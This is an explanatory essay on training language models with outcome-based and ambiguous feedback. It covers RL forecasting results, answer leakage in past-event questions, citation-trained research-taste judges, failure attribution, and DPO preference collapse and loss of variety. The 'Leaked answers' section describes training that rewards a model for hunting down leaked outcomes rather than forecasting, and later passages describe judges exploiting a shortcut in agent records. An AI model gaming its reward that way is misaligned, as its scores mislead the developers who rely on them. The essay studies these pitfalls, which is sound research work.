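Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this overconfidence in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of a model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9 per cent were that extreme. Their best system used a different algorithm, also without the division, and trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions generated by a language model. It scored 0.190 on 1,265 test questions when it combined seven forecasts per question. The original model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

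The strongest successor from 2026, judged by its controls, also trains the model to find its own evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, search a dated archive of news and then forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. They also worked out what the division does when a question has several possible outcomes. In large groups, training aims not at the true probabilities $q_k$ but at

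$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if outcome $k$ occurs. (This leaves out a small constant.) If half the forecasts for the strike are 10 per cent and half are 30, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.16 when it ends and 0.04 when it continues, so the target drops from 30 to about 10 per cent. In experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but left the model about as good at picking the likeliest outcome.

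Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events, with 3,965 combinations of event and date, and tested on 230 later events. Their Brier scores add up the errors for all possible outcomes, so they are higher than the ones above:

| Forecaster | Likeliest outcome correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
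| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 |

Training made the model somewhat better at finding evidence and much better at turning evidence into probabilities. To separate these skills, the researchers gave models fixed sets of articles and had them forecast without searching. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, did 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained model had found than with those the original had found. When the trained and original models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. On average, by a logarithmic measure, the trained model still gave the true outcome only about two-thirds of the probability that the market did, up from about half before training.

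A comparison with larger models can make this kind of training look more successful than it is. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 questions and report that it beat every frontier model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, but always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The market scored 0.189. The researchers had chosen questions on which the market was undecided, and withheld its prices because models that see them tend to copy them. Training did bring the model's probabilities closer to how often events happened, reducing its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

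### Leaked answers

A model that practises forecasting on past events might find the answer instead of predicting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways this can happen. In one, the model can infer the answer without searching, just from the fact that the question has resolved. Suppose a developer in 2025 uses the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. In one published dataset, at least 3.8 per cent of questions had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10 per cent were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by a certain date.

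Search engines can also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. They still got pages about American politics, though people came to associate the date with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. One page had the wrong date. Another was old, but the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. A model's stated training cutoff is not fully reliable either, so a developer who wants to be safe uses only events from after the model's release.

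A leaked answer inflates the score on a test, and in training it also rewards the model for looking for leaks. Afifi and colleagues therefore blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages dated after the question, and had another language model check the rest. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions instead, so training again has to wait for the outcomes.

### Lucky forecasts and quick questions

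Strict filtering can leave a model with poor evidence, and its forecast may still earn a high reward. Afifi and colleagues published a record of their trained model answering a June 2026 question about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected two of the pages the model tried to open. The model fell back on Trump's first term and an article from August 2024, and listed what he might do "if elected 2024" as an uncertainty. It gave a probability of 20 per cent. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04. The score depends only on the final probability, so training on it would also have reinforced the outdated reasoning.

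Luck tends to average out over many independent questions, but slowly. In the strike example, the correct forecast beats the overconfident one by 0.04 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A developer would need about 84 independent questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

Questions about the same period are often not independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 that thinks the next American presidential election is a coin toss. It could pick a winner and answer every question about 2025 politics on that assumption. It would do very well half the time, and it would top the rankings more often than a well-calibrated forecaster. Training on many questions about the aftermath of one election could reward the same gamble, and adding more such questions would not reveal the problem.

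Training questions also have to resolve soon. Afifi and colleagues set their forecasts 7 to 90 days before each outcome, and *Future-as-Label* set them days to several weeks before. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. This prevents some leaks but excludes most long-range questions. A model whose training data end in 2025 cannot practise on ten-year forecasts until 2035. Skill at predicting next month's central bank decision may not carry over to forecasting long-term political change, which human experts have done poorly.

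Some evidence suggests that forecasting practice helps with other tasks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training on forecasting questions generated from news also made a model hallucinate less on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Hallucinating less is useful for essays and advice, but learning to recognize when a fact is uncertain does not teach a model to judge whether a letter is tactful.

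### Where forecasting stands

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions that have not yet resolved, which rules out most leaks. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The bots had been much further behind a year earlier:

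| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots to the team did not help.

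These tournament results do not show that training on resolved forecasts works, let alone training on a model's own verdicts. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the most successful tournament systems had combined off-the-shelf models with software that gathers evidence. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Mantic's own system beat most professionals in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 without such training.

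Mantic then trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score on an older set of Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the same kind of training added only 3 points. Outcome-based training can improve a forecaster, but better general models and better research may explain most of the bots' progress in tournaments.

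### Teaching research taste from citations

The outcome of a prediction market question is what the forecaster was asked to predict, but later evidence of research quality is usually a proxy, such as citation counts. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge model on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period. The model was given the titles and abstracts and rewarded for picking the paper with more citations.

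The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. A judge based on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved on several measures:

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
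| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test. The judge still gained about 8 to 12 points when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, or papers on very similar topics, so it was not just recognising famous authors or broad subjects.

It is harder to tell whether the judge learned to predict merit or popularity. Its improvement at predicting reviewers' scores is encouraging because reviewers try to assess merit, though they may also like fashionable work. But the judge also got better at predicting online attention, which an exciting claim can attract even if it is false. In one published example, the judge correctly favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm, and its reasons included "citation momentum". A better test would use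 papers whose merit and popularity differ, such as famous findings that later failed to replicate and neglected ones that turned out to be right. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss work whose influence comes late. Papers from 2025 have had especially little time to become influential.

They also used a smaller version of the judge to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy wrote several follow-up ideas for each published paper, and as in SERL, each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three language models compared the trained policy's ideas with the original policy's and preferred the trained policy's 81.5 per cent of the time. When the rewards came from a judge without citation training, the figure was 73.0 per cent. An untrained policy would win about half the time, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement did not require training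 the judge on citations.

Nobody carried out the ideas, so the improvement may partly reflect a style that language models rate highly. The judge may also be less accurate on the policy's proposals than on published papers. If funders came to rely on such a judge, the ideas it rated highly might attract more researchers and therefore more citations, which would make its predictions look more accurate than they were.

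Experimental results test an idea more directly than citations do. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, training on these results kept the updated feedback model more accurate than the fixed one. This works when an experiment takes hours, but is much harder when it takes years. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that general scientific ability may not be a substitute for training on results.

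## What can be learned from ambiguous feedback?

Even prompt feedback may not show what to change. Suppose Maria never answers her colleague's letter. The quotation at the top may have put her off, or she may have been too busy with the funeral. Feedback can also be ambiguous about what counts as good. If six of ten bereaved readers like the letter, their votes don't show whether the other four missed something or want a different kind of letter.

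### Failures with unknown causes

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built text puzzles in which an agent has to remove an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools. In most games the usual tool, a key, works 80 per cent of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but the other tool, a hammer, always does. Whenever a tool fails, the game prints the same message, "nothing".

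If the lock has changed in a share $\nu$ of games, the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures of the key is

$$b(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

For $\nu = 0.05$, this probability, $b$, rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. The hammer works with probability $b$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-b)$, so the hammer is more likely to work once $b$ exceeds 0.44. The agent should therefore try the key twice and switch to the hammer if both attempts fail.

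The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with probability $b(k)$. The models copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22 per cent of the time after one failure and 56 per cent after two. The researchers then trained them with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for getting out of the room, without ever telling them why an attempt failed. The rates moved to 10 and 77 per cent, both closer to the best decision.

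This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. When the original games included a switch to the hammer in one of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch. When they included it in at most one of 232, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. Most runs learned to switch either for all nine rules tested or for none.

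With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Before training, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. If each attempt has probability $q$ of switching and winning, a group of $N$ attempts adds $1-(1-q)^N$ to this expected count. Across 400 runs, the count predicted which runs would learn. About one run in ten learned when the count was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

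The number of groups matters because a second winning attempt in the same group adds little. If one attempt in 100 wins by switching, 1,000 attempts in groups of four give about 9.9 groups with at least one win, but only 6.3 in groups of 100. In experiments with the same number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of four and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. More training also helped, as 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times as much training learned a switch that no run had found before.

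The largest of these models had 85 million parameters and played in a language of 108 words. The threshold of 35 is specific to that set-up, though the same way of counting still worked best across twelve changes to the training method.

### When the judge has to guess the cause

The puzzle feedback was ambiguous about causes but always right about success, because the game determined whether the agent got out. A model judging its own letters has no such check. If it wrongly concludes that Maria didn't reply because the letter was too short, the policy will write longer letters, and nothing in the loop will reveal the error.

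A wrong guess also makes the right answer harder to discover. Suppose the policy writes a plain letter once in 100 attempts, and the judge recognises it as better one time in ten. Training then rewards a plain letter once in 1,000 attempts and discourages it most other times it appears. A larger budget would only add more wrong verdicts here, although it helped with rare switches in the puzzles.

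Research on AI agents shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 could find the step that made a long task fail. With an ordinary judging prompt, they found it in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, while a more structured method reached 28 to 31 per cent.

Training a judge on known causes may not solve the problem. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on records of a text-game agent, each with one planted error in 30 steps. Untrained judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, found the error in 56 to 59 per cent of records, and judges trained on the correct labels found it almost every time. But planting an error also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, and the trained judges had learned to rely on where it stopped. When the researchers added reasoning to the later steps,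 the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points and the untrained judges' by at most 9.

Some failures have no single cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine 289 records of agents working in teams. The experts disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60 per cent of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Models that gave several explanations recovered many of the experts' different views. A judge could test such explanations by varying one feature of the letters at a time, instead of training on the most likely one. The test would still need reactions from readers.

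### How six votes out of ten become near-certainty

Suppose ten bereaved people compare a plain letter, A, with a polished one, B, and six prefer A while four prefer B. If the developer records only the majority preference, the training data are the same as if all ten had preferred A. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the model's implied probability that A is preferred to B approaches 100 per cent.

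Keeping all ten votes does not prevent this. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either letter, the odds of A after one full round of DPO are $(6/4)^{1/\beta}$. If the developer resets the reference model each round and collects the same votes again, the policy writes A this often:

| Round | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 69.2% | over 99.9% |
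| 3 | 77.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.3% | over 99.9% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this formula and reports that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even with a 51 to 49 split in favour of A, the model produces A 98 per cent of the time. Real training usually stops before the model reaches the rates the formula predicts.

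*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and shows that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent the collapse, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model's output distribution rather than towards the 6–4 split.

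Both groups propose rewarding the policy for keeping its answers varied. In the version by Slocum and colleagues, a number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this reward, and the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{6}{4}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary DPO, while $\alpha = 1$ gives a 60–40 split if the reference model has no preference. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, values in between worked best because quality fell when the policy became too varied. Their method reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for another.

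These formulas need votes from people. If a model judges the same two letters ten times and picks A six times, training amplifies that split too, but the split reflects the judge's inconsistency rather than differences among mourners.

### A mistake or a minority view

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is wrong. If readers prefer letter A by six to four because four of them overlooked that letter B gets the father's name wrong, the policy should almost always write A. But the vote would also be six to four if those four readers found a formal letter more comforting, and then the same training would remove something that many mourners want.

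According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), early methods assumed that each item had one true label and attributed disagreement to unreliable raters, while more recent ones model the raters' different perspectives. Asking the same raters again can help show which assumption fits, because a careless error often disappears the second time and a preference usually persists. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed judgments about whether one sentence follows from another and found that the differences between raters were stable rather than random.

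A stable view can still be mistaken, since people can make the same error repeatedly. For the letters, a better test would be to point out the wrong name to the four readers and see whether they change their votes.

Some training methods treat all disagreement among judges as error. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) scored a policy's answers with several judges, gave more weight to the confident judges, and dropped the answers on which the judges disagreed most. On tests of medicine and science, this worked better than using any single judge. For condolence letters, however, the same rule could discard the answers that show how readers' tastes differ.

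### Predicting how people will disagree

A judge could predict what share of readers would prefer each letter instead of naming a winner. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The study compared ordinary assistants with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which developers had trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

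On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary assistants in only 18 per cent of 50 comparisons. Yet asking the ordinary assistants to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that training on problems with one right answer, rather than reasoning itself, makes the predictions worse. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the rating guidelines the same way.

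The helpfulness ratings are closest to open-ended work. This table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual share of votes on the most divided items, without examples in the prompt:

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistants, answering immediately | 0.27 |
| Ordinary assistants, reasoning first | 0.20 |
| Reasoning models | 0.24 |
| Two small models trained on human votes | 0.09 and 0.11 |

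Ni and colleagues conclude that human votes are valuable for this task, but the small models may have learned little more than to answer near 50 per cent. The minority had at least a third of the votes on every item in this set, so always answering 50 per cent would give an error of at most 0.17. On randomly chosen items, the small models could hardly predict which answers would divide people, and the large models did slightly better. WritingPreferenceBench cannot show whether human votes are valuable for the same task with stories and poems, because it includes only pairs on which most annotators agreed.

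Reasoning did better in a later study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven reasoning models before and after they reasoned, on questions with 100 human votes each. For nearly all the models, reasoning brought their probabilities closer to the human votes, sometimes even when it made their top answer less accurate. Ni and colleagues studied a different question, because they compared models with different training rather than the same model before and after reasoning.

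Chen and colleagues also gave models one another's reasoning to read. On one set of questions, the reasoning text accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy, but only 9 per cent of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched people's votes. Most of the variation in that match depended on which model was reading. The reasoning therefore had much more influence on a model's first choice than on its estimate of how many people would choose something else.

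Developers can also train a judge to predict the split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded the judge with 1 minus the Brier score of its prediction, measured against one rater's vote. In the ten-rater example, an answer of 60 per cent earns 0.76 on average, while 100 per cent earns 0.60. After training, a 9-billion-parameter model had a mean squared error of 0.076, down from 0.107 when it reasoned without training. It also agreed with the majority more often.

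Single votes on 50,000 pairs worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000. This would make the method cheaper to use with real readers. But the votes in the experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different people, so the judge learned to predict simulated disagreement.

### Loss of variety in creative writing

A single prompt can lead to many good stories, so a loss of variety is easy to see. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave models story prompts from Reddit, including "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's published examples were about someone struggling with new authority. GPT-4o and other leading models of the time scored well for quality, but their stories were much less varied than those written by people.

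To preserve variety, the researchers multiplied each preference pair's DPO loss by the winning story's distance from the other stories for the same prompt, measured in meaning, style or both. Unusual winners then counted for more than typical ones. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this brought variety close to that of the human stories, with quality scores near those of the best models tested.

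Five of the researchers then compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | More varied | Contains the best story |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 100% to 0% | 68% to 24% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 62% to 26% | 50% to 34% |

The last difference could be due to chance. The method also lowered quality when each prompt had at most four stories, because the most typical story gets a weight of zero even if it is the best. Setting a minimum weight fixed this but reduced variety somewhat. The problem matters for self-generated practice because Yuan and colleagues took only four answers per prompt. And if all four drafts of Maria's letter open with a quotation, giving more weight to the most unusual draft won't remove the quotation.

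Newer methods still trade variety against quality. In tests reported by *Creative Priming* (2026), one method raised a variety score from 12 to 26 but lowered quality from 90.5 to 87.5. Another raised quality to 93.6 but slightly lowered variety. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* adds that common measures of variety, which compare words or overall meaning, can miss repetition. Even after training meant to preserve variety, stories converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening. In a more extreme case, most of the stories in one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments shared the same opening line.

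### Whether a settled style is a fault

Users may want a model that has settled on a good style. Someone who asks for one condolence letter has little use for variety. If 60 per cent of people prefer style A, 40 per cent prefer style B, and the model knows nothing about the reader, always writing A pleases 60 per cent of people. Matching the 60–40 split pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. Some variety is also bad writing. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that models with further training produced less varied answers than pretrained ones, but more variety when the measure also took quality into account.

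This defence is weaker when the user asks for several drafts or describes the reader. If a policy writes A 98.3 per cent of the time, a reader who prefers B has about a 3 per cent chance of getting one in two drafts, compared with 64 per cent under a 60–40 policy. A strong default for A is harmless if the model can still write both letters well and chooses B whenever the prompt suggests that the reader would like it, but it is harmful if the model has lost the ability to write B.

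The model's own score could rise whether its judgment had improved or its taste had narrowed. Comparing the model before and after training on these measures would help to tell the two apart:

| Measurement | Better judgment | Narrower taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from readers, grouped by the style they preferred beforehand | Rise in both groups | Rise for the majority and fall for the minority |
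| The judge's predictions of how readers will vote | More accurate where readers agree, and no more certain where they are divided | More certain everywhere |
| Letters written for a reader whom the prompt describes as liking a formal style | Good formal letters | Plain letters, or poor formal ones |
| Variety of openings and emotional arcs among answers that readers rate highly | About the same or greater | Smaller |

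The second measurement requires votes from several people on each pair, even if the judge learned from single votes. One vote per pair is enough to check whether the judge's probabilities are right on average, but not whether it correctly predicts which letters readers will disagree about.
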